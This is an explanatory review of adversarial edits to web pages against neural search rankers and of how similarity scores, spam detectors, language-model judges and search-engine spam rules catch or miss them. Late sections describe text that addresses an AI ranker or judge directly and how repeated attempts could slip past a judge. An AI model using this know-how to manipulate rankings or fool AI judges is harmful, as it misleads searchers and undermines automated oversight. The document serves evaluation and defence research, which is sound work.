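The Universal Sentence Encoder, which Wu and colleagues used, is a model that Google trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors of 512 numbers. The score is the cosine between the original document's vector u and the altered document's vector v:

Sim = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The numerator multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. If each text were represented by only two numbers, texts with vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Identical texts score 1. Wu and colleagues multiply the result by 100.

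They encoded each document whole for the document-level score. For the sentence-level score, they split both versions into sentences, compared the sentences in pairs and averaged the results. They also reported the share of words changed, assuming that a page with fewer changes keeps more of its meaning.

They compared PRADA with cruder edits that changed 50 words in a long document or 20 in a short passage. Some replaced the opening words with random words or with each word's nearest neighbour in an embedding space. Others overwrote a run of words with the query's words or with text from higher-ranked pages.

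| Edit | Long documents: words changed | Document-level score | Sentence-level score | Short passages: words changed | Document-level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 4.0% | 95.2 | 96.2 | 7.8% | 93.2 |
| Opening words replaced by nearest neighbours | 13.0% | 94.3 | 94.9 | 24.5% | 85.9 |
| Text from higher-ranked pages | 12.9% | 91.2 | 91.7 | 24.3% | 86.8 |
| Opening words replaced at random | 13.0% | 90.9 | 92.0 | 24.5% | 78.1 |
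| Query words repeated | 12.8% | 87.9 | 89.1 | 24.0% | 85.6 |

Replacing the first fifty words of a page at random makes its opening nonsense, yet the page still scores 90.9. PRADA scores only 4.3 points higher, with less than a third as many words changed. On long documents, the score fell by 1.2 points for each 1% of words PRADA changed and by 0.7 for each 1% replaced at random. On short passages, it fell by about 0.9 for both. These rates are only a rough guide, because the first few changes may lower the score more than later ones, but they suggest that much of PRADA's high score comes from making few edits.

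A short passage with the query's words repeated in it scored 85.6, almost the same as one with a quarter of its words replaced by their nearest neighbours. The candidate passages are already on roughly the same subject as the query, so extra query words barely change a passage's vector.

### What people thought of the same edits

Wu and colleagues' three labellers also rated how much of the original meaning survived. They gave a 2 for complete consistency, a 1 if a reader could still understand the original information, and a 0 if the altered text no longer related to the original. Pages stuffed with query words averaged 0.43 and PRADA's pages averaged 1.37. That gap is almost half of the human scale, but the two attacks differ by only 7.3 points out of 100 on the similarity score.

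An average of 1.37 means that at most 68% of the ratings were 2, so labellers found some loss of meaning at least three times out of ten. For the stuffed pages, at least 57% of the ratings were 0. A page can therefore have a similarity score of 87.9 even when most people think it has lost its original meaning.

The 378 readers in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* judged attacks on review classifiers more harshly. Asked whether an altered review preserved the original's meaning, they could answer "no" (1), "somehow" (2), "almost" (3) or "yes" (4), and their answers averaged 2.11. CLARE, the attack that added the fewest grammar errors, tied for the lowest meaning score, 1.7. It uses a language model to fill gaps in a sentence, and a word that fits the gap can still reverse the review's meaning.

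### Why a reversed sentence scores high

Document length is one reason, because averaging over a long text hides the effect of a few changed words, as it does with perplexity. Wu and colleagues chose a version of the encoder that averages a text's word vectors before a small network processes the result, because it handles long documents quickly. The sentence-level score is also an average, so if one sentence in fifty drops to 0.6 and the others stay at 1, the score is still 0.992. Using the lowest sentence score instead would avoid this.

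*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) reports that many attacks on text classifiers compare only a window of about 15 words around each swap. This reduces the effect of text length on the similarity score, but these scores can also miss changes in meaning in short texts. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* changes "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and the Universal Sentence Encoder still gives the pair a similarity score of 0.93.

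An embedding mostly captures a text's topic, which a sentence and its negation share. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", whose vectors lie close together. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls this negation blindness and finds it in newer general-purpose embedding models.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grant funding that differ only in the phrases "may be available" and "may very well be available". Their similarity is 0.96 under SONAR, a sentence encoder from Meta. Oddly, the similarity rises to 0.98 when the paper negates one of them.

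A high similarity score from the encoder is still some evidence that the meaning has survived. For *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, John Morris ran one attack that swapped in synonyms to fool a classifier and another that swapped in three antonyms while trying to keep the similarity score high. At any given threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often, but the antonym attack succeeded often enough to make the score unreliable for judging a single page.

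### Setting the threshold by asking people

An attack rejects edits that score below a cut-off, which researchers have often chosen without checking it against human judgement. For *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues showed paid online workers each original text beside its altered version, with the differences highlighted. Ten workers per pair rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. The researchers required an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70.

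The wording of the question affects people's answers. Morris and colleagues found that people asked whether two texts are "similar" tend to say yes when the texts share most of their words, even if the meaning differs.

They then looked for thresholds that would satisfy the workers:

- For single words, they asked whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and settled on a minimum similarity of 0.9. TextFooler had used 0.5.
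- For whole texts, they tried cut-offs from 0.95 to 0.99. At 0.98, workers agreed on average that the meaning had survived. This figure applies to a version of BERT tuned for similarity, so it can't simply be carried over to the Universal Sentence Encoder.

With both thresholds and a grammar check in place, TextFooler's success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Most of its earlier successes had depended on edits that people wouldn't accept as preserving the meaning.

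The researchers also removed one rule at a time. The attack's success rate rose to 23–45% without the whole-text threshold and to 53–87% without the single-word threshold, which was therefore the main obstacle.

This is a concern for PRADA, which takes its replacements from the same embedding space as TextFooler and also accepts any word with a similarity of at least 0.5. Wu and colleagues did not report a run with a stricter limit. A stricter limit might reduce the success of a ranking attack less than that of an attack on a classifier, because a ranking attack counts as successful if the page rises by a single place.

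Chiang and Lee tested how well that embedding space supplies synonyms by listing the 30 nearest neighbours of words that TextFooler had replaced in news articles. On average, about one of the 30 was a synonym according to WordNet, a database of English word senses, and it was usually a synonym for the wrong sense. Another one or two were different forms of the same word. The remaining 27 or so were neither. WordNet is strict, so some of these may be acceptable substitutes, but Chiang and Lee describe most of them as unrelated.

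Taking replacements directly from WordNet doesn't ensure that they keep the original meaning. Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 swaps by PWWS, an attack that does this, and only 20% used a synonym for the right sense. In their example review, "I highly recommend it", replacing "recommend" with "commend" keeps the meaning, but "urge" belongs to the other sense of the word, as in urging people not to travel. They also found that sentence similarity barely separates synonyms from antonyms.

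*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes an encoder that is meant to be less easily confused by antonyms.

### Entailment models as an alternative

An entailment model reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Such a model should detect a reversal of meaning that cosine similarity misses. In an example from *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, the model was 99.8% confident that "Two bearded men sit side by side" implies "Two men are sitting down" and 99.9% confident that it contradicts "Two women are standing down".

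To test whether two texts mean the same thing, a researcher can run the model in both directions and require each text to imply the other. Neither the PRADA paper nor the 2024 version of the EMPRA paper does this. A single well-chosen example is weak evidence that this test would work on web pages.

Entailment models are also easy to attack, and were among those that TextFooler fooled about 95% of the time under its loose limits. Its success rate against them fell to between 7% and 15% under tighter limits, so some of the earlier "errors" were probably correct responses to a changed meaning. An attacker who knows that a search engine uses an entailment model could still search for edits that pass the model's check and raise the page's rank.

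An insertion attack that adds one sentence leaves the rest of the page intact, so the altered page normally implies the original. The original doesn't imply the altered page, because it lacks the added claim. The same is true of a legitimate update that adds a sentence. The two-way test would therefore reject nearly all additions, and a one-way test would accept nearly all of them.

### One sentence about prenatal vitamins

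In an example from Bigdeli and colleagues, the query asks whether anyone can take prenatal vitamins, and the passage doesn't answer it. IDEM added the sentence "Children, not pregnant mothers, cannot take prenatal vitamins" to the start of the passage and left the other 43 words unchanged.

A test based on changed words would find that every original word is still there. A similarity score would hardly react either. Suppose that the encoder only averages word vectors, that the 43 old words average to a vector of length 1, and that the eight new words average to another vector of length 1. Even if the new sentence had nothing to do with the passage, so that the cosine between these two vectors was 0, the old and new versions of the passage would have a similarity of

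43 / √(43² + 8²) = 0.98.

With a more realistic cosine of 0.7 between the new sentence and the old text, the result is 0.99. The real encoder is more complicated, but the calculation shows how little eight words can affect the result. The result would be the same if the sentence said that children can take the vitamins.

The passage never mentions children, so nothing in it supports the new claim, and an entailment model would find no contradiction either. The sentence is also easy to misread, because a woman who skims it may notice "pregnant mothers" and "cannot take" and get the opposite of the intended advice.

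The other attacks damaged the meaning in different ways. EMPRA's sentence says that anyone can take a prenatal vitamin during pregnancy "to increase their daily requirements for these nutrients", whereas the original says that pregnancy increases the requirements and the vitamins help meet them. EMPRA takes the vector of one of the page's own sentences, moves it in small steps towards the query or a top-ranked page, and converts the result back into words. Its output can therefore blend two statements into one that neither source made. GPT-4's rewrite describes folate as the synthetic form of folic acid, when folic acid is the synthetic form of folate.

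Bigdeli and colleagues' formal definition of an attack requires the "core content similarity" between the original and altered passages to stay above a threshold. But none of the quality measures in the 2024 version of their paper compares an altered passage with its original, so the results don't show how often the attacks met this requirement.

### When a higher rank is earned

Replacing "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack" keeps a page's meaning but makes the page more useful to a worried searcher. An edit can also change the meaning of an irrelevant page without making it any more relevant. Researchers therefore have to judge relevance separately from meaning, by asking people to read the query and the page.

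The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation programme run by the US standards institute NIST, has graded the relevance of MS MARCO passages on four levels. An irrelevant passage has nothing to do with the query, and a related one is on the subject but doesn't answer it. A highly relevant passage contains an answer that may be unclear or buried in other material, and a perfectly relevant one is devoted to the query and answers it. A cheaper method is to ask several crowd workers for a yes-or-no judgement of relevance and take the majority.

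On the TREC scale, the original passage about vitamins is "related". Query+ adds only the question, so the passage should keep that grade and doesn't deserve its rise to first place. The IDEM and EMPRA versions are harder to grade. Each offers something like an answer, and an assessor who doesn't check the facts might move the passage up a grade. The ranking would then match the assessor's grade, and the harm would come from the false or muddled answer instead of from a ranking error.

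In the papers that introduced PRADA, IDEM and EMPRA, human annotators did not grade relevance again after the edit, even though EMPRA's annotators could see the query.

Wu and colleagues treat their target pages as irrelevant because MS MARCO's long-document collection marks only one relevant document for each query. But annotators may never have judged the other pages, such as the one ranked 15th, so some of the rises in rank that count as successes for PRADA may have been deserved.

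### Edits that keep the quality of a page

In *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification*, Goren, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2020) checked the relevance of documents after editing them. They wanted a legitimate tool that helps authors compete for rank without making their pages worse. Their bot replaces one sentence of a document with a sentence from a document that ranks higher for the same query.

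To teach the bot which swaps to make, the researchers scored each possible swap for rank gain and coherence. They measured coherence with two tests of whether people could spot the edit. In one, five annotators saw both versions with the swapped sentence highlighted and guessed which was the original. In the other, five annotators saw only the altered version and tried to identify the replacement. The coherence score was higher when more annotators failed.

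The bot then competed against students trying to rank their own documents of up to 150 words first. Each of the 15 live contests had five documents. Crowd workers judged quality and relevance, and a yes required three of five votes. The ranker was LambdaMART, an older machine-learning method that used 25 features of the text, so the results may not carry over to a neural ranker.

| Live contests, before and after one round of edits | Average rank | High quality | Relevant |
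|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 3.13 → 2.67 | 100% → 93% | 87% → 87% |
| Students | 3.20 → 3.40 | 87% → 90% | 93% → 87% |
| Same document as the bot's, left unedited | 3.13 → 3.40 | 100% → 100% | 87% → 87% |

The bot gained about half a place in the ranking, while one of its 15 documents lost its high-quality label. The researchers didn't test for statistical significance because they had only 15 queries.

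They also ran the bot on 113 documents from an earlier competition with 31 queries. Its versions had an average rank of 2.67, against 3.25 for the unedited documents, and about 98% of them kept their high quality. Crowd workers judged 99% of the bot's versions relevant, but only 82% of the unedited documents. If these judgments are right, many of the documents that rose deserved their higher rank. However, the labels for the unedited documents appear to come from the earlier competition, so part of the gain in relevance may reflect different annotators. The live contests showed no gain in relevance.

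The bot didn't have to keep the meaning of the original. Goren and colleagues list faithfulness to the original as a third goal but say they didn't address it directly. Replacing the author's statement with a competitor's can produce a good, relevant page.

Wu and colleagues cite this paper as the model for one of their spam baselines, which overwrites part of a page with text from higher-ranked pages. The bot also uses text from higher-ranked pages, but it replaces a whole sentence and chooses it partly for its fit with the sentences around it. The spam baseline starts at a random point and overwrites a fixed number of words.

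When Goren and colleagues let the bot continue for two more rounds, the quality of its documents fell each time, partly because it sometimes inserted the same sentence twice, but their relevance didn't fall. *CHASE* (2026) followed documents through 20 rounds of optimisation against a ranking system that never changed. Quality stayed fairly stable in several subject areas, but a high rank became a less reliable sign of quality.

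## What do spam detectors and language-model judges look for?

Grammar checkers, perplexity filters and similarity scores measure properties of a text that an attack may damage as a side effect. Designers of spam detectors try to measure the manipulation itself, or how far a page's owner has arranged its words or links to rank higher for a query. More recently, researchers have also begun to ask language models whether someone wrote a text to influence a ranking.

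### How OSD scores a page

According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the usual spam detector in papers on ranking attacks is OSD (Online Spam Detection). *OSD* (Zhou and Pei, 2009) presented it as a browser plug-in that would show a spam score for each page a person opened. A browser has no copy of the whole web and no large set of labelled spam to learn from, so the score had to be calculated from the page itself and a few search engine queries.

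OSD scores a page's links and its words separately. The ranking papers use only the word score, which Zhou and Pei call term spamicity. It builds on TF-IDF, a formula that search engines used long before neural rankers. Under TF-IDF, a page earns more points for a query word the more often it uses the word and the rarer the word is on the web. Zhou and Pei reasoned that a spammer would try to collect as many of these points as possible. OSD therefore divides the page's TF-IDF score by the highest score that a page of the same length could reach with the same keywords:

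spamicity = TFIDF(page) / TFIDF_max(page).

The result lies between 0 and 1. OSD has no access to the searcher's query, so it treats every keyword on the page as a possible query word.

In *A Spamicity Approach to Web Spam Detection*, the 2008 paper behind OSD, Zhou, Pei and Tang prove that a page reaches the maximum by using every keyword once and filling the remaining places with the rarest one.

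Suppose a page has 100 keyword occurrences and 50 different keywords. Forty-nine of the keywords appear on one web page in ten, which gives each a rarity weight of 10. The other appears on one page in a thousand and has a weight of 1,000. If the page uses the rare word once, its spamicity is

(1 × 1,000 + 99 × 10) / (51 × 1,000 + 49 × 10) = 1,990 / 51,490 = 0.04.

If the owner replaces nine ordinary words with the rare one, so that it appears ten times, the score rises to 0.21. OSD is therefore suited to detecting keyword stuffing, in which an owner repeats a few words that are usually rarer than the others on the page.

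Synonyms hardly affect the score. If the owner swaps four ordinary words for equally common ones that the page didn't use before, it stays at 0.04. One unusual synonym, found on one page in 5,000, would lower it to 0.03, because the new word raises the possible maximum by more than it raises the page's own score. (These weights follow Zhou and Pei's definition. Many search programs use the logarithm of the ratio, which would make the differences smaller.)

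### What the threshold means

OSD flags a page when its spamicity reaches a threshold, β, which the user sets according to how much spam they will tolerate. Zhou and colleagues tested several values of β on 8,239 British web pages, 767 of which volunteers had labelled as spam. For the term score, a β of 0.65 gave the best balance between catching spam and not flagging normal pages.

The first word-based score was the weakest of the three scores the researchers tested. They attribute this to its assumption that searchers are equally likely to type any keyword on the page. A second word-based score, which combines six signs of spam, including repeated keywords in the title, text in the same colour as the background, and keywords packed into the web address, did better. The papers on ranking attacks chose the first, simpler score.

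Wu and colleagues ran the detector on long documents with thresholds between 0.05 and 0.08, about a tenth of the value that worked best in 2008. They don't explain the choice, but a low threshold makes some sense for their spam pages. The repeated query words are only a small part of a long document, so even a keyword-stuffed page scores far below its maximum.

| Threshold β | Pages with repeated query words flagged | PRADA pages flagged |
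|---|---|---|
| 0.080 | 81.0% | 7.1% |
| 0.070 | 90.2% | 9.3% |
| 0.060 | 96.2% | 13.9% |
| 0.050 | 99.4% | 19.2% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that PRADA evades spam detection much more easily than repetition does. That is true of the detector they used, OSD, but PRADA was almost bound to pass. OSD measures how far a page exploits TF-IDF, which rewards repetition, while PRADA exploits a neural ranker by replacing scattered words with near-synonyms. An attack that seldom repeats a word gives OSD almost nothing to measure, so clumsy phrases such as "constitution monarchy" and "did japan has" don't raise the page's spam score.

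Wu and colleagues also don't report how many of the original pages OSD flagged. A PRADA page keeps about 96% of its original words, so the originals probably scored much the same. If so, OSD would have flagged most of the 19.2% before the attack, and a threshold of 0.05 would be too low for any search engine to use. The table clearly shows an effect only on the stuffed pages, which human labellers had also rejected 94% of the time.

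Later attack papers kept using the OSD test. Liu and colleagues applied it to RELEVANT, and a 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues applied it to an attack that combines edits of different sizes. *Attack-in-the-Chain* (2024), in which a language model builds up an edit step by step, reports detection rates from 6.3% to 38.2% at four settings and takes them as a sign that its texts are natural. The newest insertion attacks have rules that make such tests easier to pass. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli and colleagues forbid the inserted sentence to contain the query, partly to avoid filters, but require it to use at least five key terms, or close equivalents, from the query and the top-ranked pages.

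A detector that compared the page with the query might catch more of these edits, but a good answer also matches its query closely. Chen and colleagues found this problem in their 2023 study of defences, which tested OSD as a filter and detectors trained on altered passages. Giving a trained detector the query could make it more likely to reject relevant pages.

### Older detectors that learned from examples

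Before OSD, most detectors learned to recognise spam from pages that people had labelled. Zhou and colleagues describe several. Fetterly and colleagues found that spam sites often had long host names full of dashes and digits, and pages that all had almost the same number of words. They also looked for pages assembled from passages copied from elsewhere. *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (Ntoulas and colleagues, 2006) added more measures of a page's text and combined them in a decision tree, a program that sorts pages by a series of yes-or-no tests.

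Cormack, Smucker and Clarke applied the approach on a much larger scale in *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets* (2011). They scored the roughly half a billion English pages in ClueWeb09, a research copy of the web from 2009. Researchers have since used the scores to remove likely spam before testing a search method.

*Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations* (2018) cites the Waterloo paper, but PRADA, RELEVANT, *Attack-in-the-Chain* and the 2024 combined attack all report OSD instead. A trained detector would be a harder test for these attacks because it could pick up signs of spam other than repetition. It might still miss most altered documents, because these classifiers were trained on pages that were spam throughout, and adding one sentence or swapping a few words barely changes a page.

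### GEO-Bench: asking a language model about intent

A language-model judge needs no formula for spam. The researcher describes in plain words what counts as manipulation, and the model returns a verdict on each text. The largest test of this method on edited texts comes from generative engine optimisation, in which sellers edit their product descriptions to rise in lists that language models compile. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, applied 15 methods of doing this to 729 descriptions. Most were of products, and a few dozen came from books, news, debates, video games and web pages. The methods fall into three groups:

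- Three gradient attacks use the ranker's internal weights to choose a string of tokens, which they add to the end of the description.
- Two methods ask a language model to write a persuasive addition. Zero-Shot asks once. TAP writes many versions, tries them on the ranker and keeps the best.
- Ten methods have a language model rewrite the whole description in a set style, for example with added quotations or statistics, or in a more authoritative tone. The paper calls these white-hat, since the writer never consults the ranker.

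Each ranker received a request such as "I am looking for a blender" and a list of seven to ten items to put in order. There were four language-model rankers and one cross-encoder. The researchers shuffled each list into ten different orders and took the item's median rank, because language models favour some positions in a list. They then calculated

rank gain = (rank before − rank after) / (length of list − 1),

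so an item that climbs from last to first gains 1. A gain of 0.05 in a list of ten is less than half a place.

The researchers used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, as the judge. They asked it whether a description contained content meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer, and took the probability of a "yes" as the description's suspicion score. They measured the judge's performance by AUROC and by the number of edited descriptions that crossed a threshold set to flag 6% of the originals. They chose 6% because a simple word list, with entries such as "best" and "top choice", flagged about that share of originals.

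| Edit | Rank gain, main ranker | Judge's AUROC | Flagged by judge | Flagged by word list | Gain left after judge's filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, Llama as writer | 0.179 | 0.95 | 60% | 44% | 0.074 |
| TAP, Qwen as writer | 0.177 | 0.88 | 22% | 43% | 0.136 |
| Several styles combined | 0.125 | 0.91 | 31% | 74% | 0.108 |
| Quotations added | 0.105 | 0.98 | 76% | 40% | 0.020 |
| Citations added | 0.098 | 0.93 | 63% | 42% | 0.030 |
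| Statistics added | 0.090 | 0.96 | 74% | 19% | 0.021 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.72 | 10% | 31% | 0.078 |
| Summary for language models added | 0.079 | 0.83 | 18% | 39% | 0.075 |
| Zero-Shot | 0.053 | 0.80 | 15% | 37% | 0.046 |
| StealthRank (gradient attack) | 0.031 | 1.00 | 100% | 54% | 0.000 |

The judge's AUROC was at least 0.70 for every method that gained 0.05 or more. Rewrites for fluency or in simple language were the hardest to detect, both with an AUROC of 0.47, but they gained almost nothing. Nimase and colleagues conclude that effective manipulation is detectable.

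As a filter, though, the judge missed many of the edits that worked. It caught about three-quarters of the added quotations and statistics but only a tenth of the rewrites in an authoritative tone, not much more than the 6% of originals it flagged by mistake. Advertising copy already sounds confident, so the judge may have trouble detecting when a rewrite makes it more confident. The researchers used a milder prompt for this style than the original, which had asked for guarantee-like claims, so bolder rewrites might be easier to catch. For the authoritative tone, the added summary and the combined styles, over 90% of the edits that moved an item into first place passed the filter.

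With equal numbers of original and edited descriptions, the judge would be right about 85% of the time for added quotations, 63% for the combined styles and 52% for an authoritative tone. The human panels that judged PRADA on short passages were right 54% to 62% of the time, though they judged different texts and answered a different question.

### How a high AUROC can hide a weak filter

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the judge gives an edited description a 5% probability of "yes" and an original 1%, it has ranked them correctly, but a filter that flags texts above 50% will pass both. A judge can therefore rank almost every edited description above almost every original and still catch few of the edited ones at a useful threshold.

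The scores also varied between collections. The researchers calculated AUROC within each of the five collections and averaged the results, so it didn't matter if the judge rated one collection's originals as more suspicious than another's. However, such differences affect a filter that uses one threshold for all five. When the researchers set the threshold to flag 5% of originals on average, the judge flagged none of the 399 originals in the largest collection and 17% of the 30 in a small one called STSData. A lower threshold would have caught more edits in the largest collection while flagging few originals. When they chose the threshold using the other four collections, the judge flagged 43% of STSData's originals.

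This problem would probably be harder for a search engine, because web pages differ far more than product descriptions do. The word list's results hint at this, since it flagged about 4% of originals or fewer in each of the four product collections but 20% in the fifth, which includes news and debate articles.

The word list and the judge caught different edits. The list flagged 74% of the combined rewrites, most of which the judge missed, but only 19% of the added statistics, most of which the judge caught. When the researchers removed every description that either method flagged, including 10% of the originals, no rewriting style kept a gain above 0.046, while TAP with Qwen as its writer kept 0.081. A perplexity filter would have helped only against the gradient attacks.

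### What the benchmark leaves open

The gains in the table come from a language model that ranks a whole list at once, while most attacks on web documents target a cross-encoder. The order of methods from most to least effective was similar across the four language-model rankers, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94, but the cross-encoder's order correlated with theirs at only 0.17 to 0.59.

On the cross-encoder, adding quotations lowered an item's rank by 0.103 and adding statistics lowered it by 0.029, so the rewrites that the judge catches best would not help an attacker there. Adding a summary was the most effective method, because a summary restates what the product is and so matches the query more closely. It raised rank by 0.288, or about two and a half places in a list of ten, and the judge flagged only 18% of these summaries. An inserted sentence about the query's subject, such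 as IDEM's, is more like these summaries than like a rewrite full of quotations.

The two versions of TAP give another reason to doubt the judge. It caught 60% of the additions written by Llama but only 22% of those written by Qwen, although both versions were equally effective. The judge is the same model as the Qwen writer and may be less likely to flag its own phrasing. Alternatively, Qwen may write subtler advertising. A second judge from another company would help settle this, but the study used only one.

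The study also uses only one judge prompt and no human readers, so it can't show whether the flagged descriptions would look manipulated to a shopper. The researchers point out that none of the attackers tried to fool the judge, so the detection rates may be optimistic. A stronger judge than Qwen2.5-14B might do better.

The measured gains can also depend on the evaluation method. With the same texts and ranking model, StealthRank's additions gained 0.25 on average under the attack's own evaluation script and 0.05 under the benchmark's. Researchers who test a judge on "effective" attacks therefore need to know how that effectiveness was measured.

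### A judge that is also the writer

Bigdeli, Bagheri and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*, used a language-model judge on whole documents instead of edits. They showed GPT-4o up to three examples of harmful health pages and had it write a new one that gives false advice for a query. The queries came from two TREC test collections on health misinformation, one about COVID-19 treatments and the other about medical treatments in general. In a separate step, GPT-4o judged whether each document was adversarial. With examples taken from other queries, 82.9% of the COVID documents and 94.3% of the general ones passed this check.

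Their second writer, a smaller model based on DeepSeek, seemed better at avoiding detection, with pass rates of 97.9% and 96.5%. But the researchers also had GPT-4o check whether each document promoted the false position it was supposed to, and on the COVID queries 67.9% of GPT-4o's documents did, compared with only 31.1% of DeepSeek's. Many of DeepSeek's documents may have passed because they contained little that was false. Combined with the pass rates, these results imply that at least 51% of GPT-4o's documents both carried the false message and passed, compared with at most 31% of DeepSeek's.

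The results also include no pass rate for accurate health pages. If GPT-4o flagged 10% of those, a pass rate of 94.3% would mean that it flagged false documents less often than accurate ones. The task also differs from finding an altered page, since a judge can flag a document for claiming that an ineffective treatment works, even if nothing about the writing seems odd. This may be why GPT-4o flagged more than half of the COVID documents from a simpler method, which gave the writer only the false position to argue for and no examples.

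AI-text detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a text, so they could in principle find a sentence that a language model has added to a page. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025), a benchmark for such detectors, reports that they become much less accurate after small changes to a text, paraphrasing or deliberate errors, and that they are sensitive to its length. An inserted sentence of at most twelve words gives a detector little text to judge, and the rest of the page is the owner's text.

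The weak detection results in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* suggest that even whole planted snippets are hard to find this way. People are not a reliable fallback either, since *Beyond Easy Wins* cites studies in which they recognised machine-written text barely better than chance.

### How well judges match people

Neither GEO-Bench nor the health study compares the judge's verdicts with human ones. The best recent comparison comes from a related field, where researchers try to make chatbots produce harmful answers and use language models to judge whether the attacks worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked such judges against 6,642 answers that people had labelled, and found them on average only slightly better than a coin toss.

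The sample explains part of this poor result. To save labelling effort, the researchers kept only answers that one automatic judge had called harmful. People agreed with that judge on 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper gives 22% as the share of harmless answers, but this is a mistake, because it also says that the counts fall as the harm rating rises.) The researchers then measured the accuracy of four other judges on a balanced set of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful and half harmless according to people. The first judge had wrongly called every harmless answer in that set harmful. The four would probably do better on a full mix, which includes many plain refusals.

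The study is still a reason for caution when using a judge to measure attacks. Earlier tests had found that such judges agreed well with people, but those tests didn't include the distorted texts that attacks produce. A judge that recognises ordinary spam may likewise do worse on text that a program has optimised for a ranker. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, generates up to 10,000 attempts and keeps any that the judge accepts as harmful. Some of its apparent successes were the judge's errors, and more attempts make at least one such error more likely.

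### Text that sways its judge

An attacker can try to influence a language-model judge through the text it is judging. One of StealthRank's additions in GEO-Bench ends with a direct instruction to the ranker, and an attacker could address the judge in the same way. The judge caught all of StealthRank's additions, but they were partly gibberish and were not written with the judge in mind.

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in judges that rate relevance, which search companies and academics use in place of paid assessors. Alaofi and colleagues (2024) found that putting the query or its keywords into a random passage could sometimes lead GPT-4 to judge the passage relevant. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, found that the same method had little or no effect on two other judges, but that both were highly vulnerable to inserted sentences of arbitrary content.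 A model that resists keyword stuffing can therefore still accept a passage with an added sentence that doesn't belong there, which is the kind of edit that insertion attacks make.

Judges also respond to style. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites one study in which an apology at the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%, and another in which optimised attacks made judges label every harmful answer safe. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies on the security of these judges and found significant vulnerabilities.

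An attacker may be able to get past a judge by writing several versions of an edit, without tailoring any of them to the judge. Suppose a judge catches 75% of a certain kind of edit, about the rate for added quotations and statistics in GEO-Bench, and its mistakes are independent from one version to the next. The chance that at least one version passes is then 68% with four versions and 94% with ten. Real mistakes aren't independent, since a judge that rejects one quotation will probably reject a similar one, so the attacker would need more versions. But IDEM already generates up to 500 candidate sentences for each passage, and an attacker using it would only have to add the judge's verdict to the criteria for choosing among them. The attacker doesn't need access to the search engine's own judge, provided that a public model makes similar mistakes.

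## How does a search engine's spam review decide?

A website owner whose edits get past annotators, filters and language-model judges still has to pass the search engine's spam review. Search engines publish spam rules and enforce them with programs and human reviewers. Most of these rules concern why an owner did something and whether it helps the searcher, and only a few concern how the text reads.

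### What Google and Bing forbid

Google's current spam policies define spam as techniques used to "deceive users or manipulate our Search systems" into showing content prominently. Until March 2025, the definition referred to "web content" designed for these purposes, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Goes After Spam Practices vs Spam Content* (2025). The new wording defines spam by the site owner's conduct rather than by the page.

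The policies name more than a dozen practices. These five bear most closely on edited pages:

- Keyword stuffing is filling a page with keywords or numbers to manipulate its ranking, often in lists or out of context.
- Hidden text is text that visitors can't easily see, such as white words on a white background or words in a font of size zero.
- Link spam is creating links mainly to raise a page's ranking, for example by buying them or having a program post them.
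- Scaled content abuse is generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, with little value to users, "no matter how it's created".
- Site reputation abuse is publishing somebody else's content on a well-regarded site mainly to borrow that site's ranking, as when a medical site carries a page about the best casinos.

Purpose is part of each of these definitions. Google also reserves the right to act against practices that aren't on the list, so any edit made only to raise a page's rank falls under the general definition, however natural it looks. For example, replacing "today" with "currently" breaks Google's rules if the owner does it because a program found that it raises the ranker's score, but not if the owner prefers the word, even though the resulting pages are identical.

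An older definition, from 2011 slides by Parthasarathy of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, adds the condition that a spam page uses spam techniques to inflate its ranking "in a way that adds no value to the user". Under that definition, an inserted sentence that answers the query correctly might not be spam, but IDEM's sentence about wearing a baby on the back probably would be.

Microsoft rewrote Bing's guidelines in February 2026, Search Engine Journal reported. The section on keyword stuffing is now called "Keyword Stuffing and Artificially Engineered Language" and also covers text designed to trigger citations or responses from AI systems. No other published rule describes so closely what programs like PRADA and Brittle-BERT do. Bing may demote sites it finds spammy or remove them from its results, according to the introduction quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing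 Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)*.

Microsoft used to treat all machine-written text as malicious, but now objects to large-scale content that nobody has checked. Google likewise objects to mass-producing unhelpful pages, not to using a language model. Having GPT-4 rewrite one page therefore breaks neither engine's rules unless it is done to manipulate the ranking.

### Where the quality of the writing matters

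Google illustrates link spam with a short text about weddings, which tells readers they "will have to pick the best ring" and will also need flowers and a dress. The text is spam because somebody paid for the links in it. Its English is dull but correct, so a grammar checker would pass it, and a perplexity filter probably would too.

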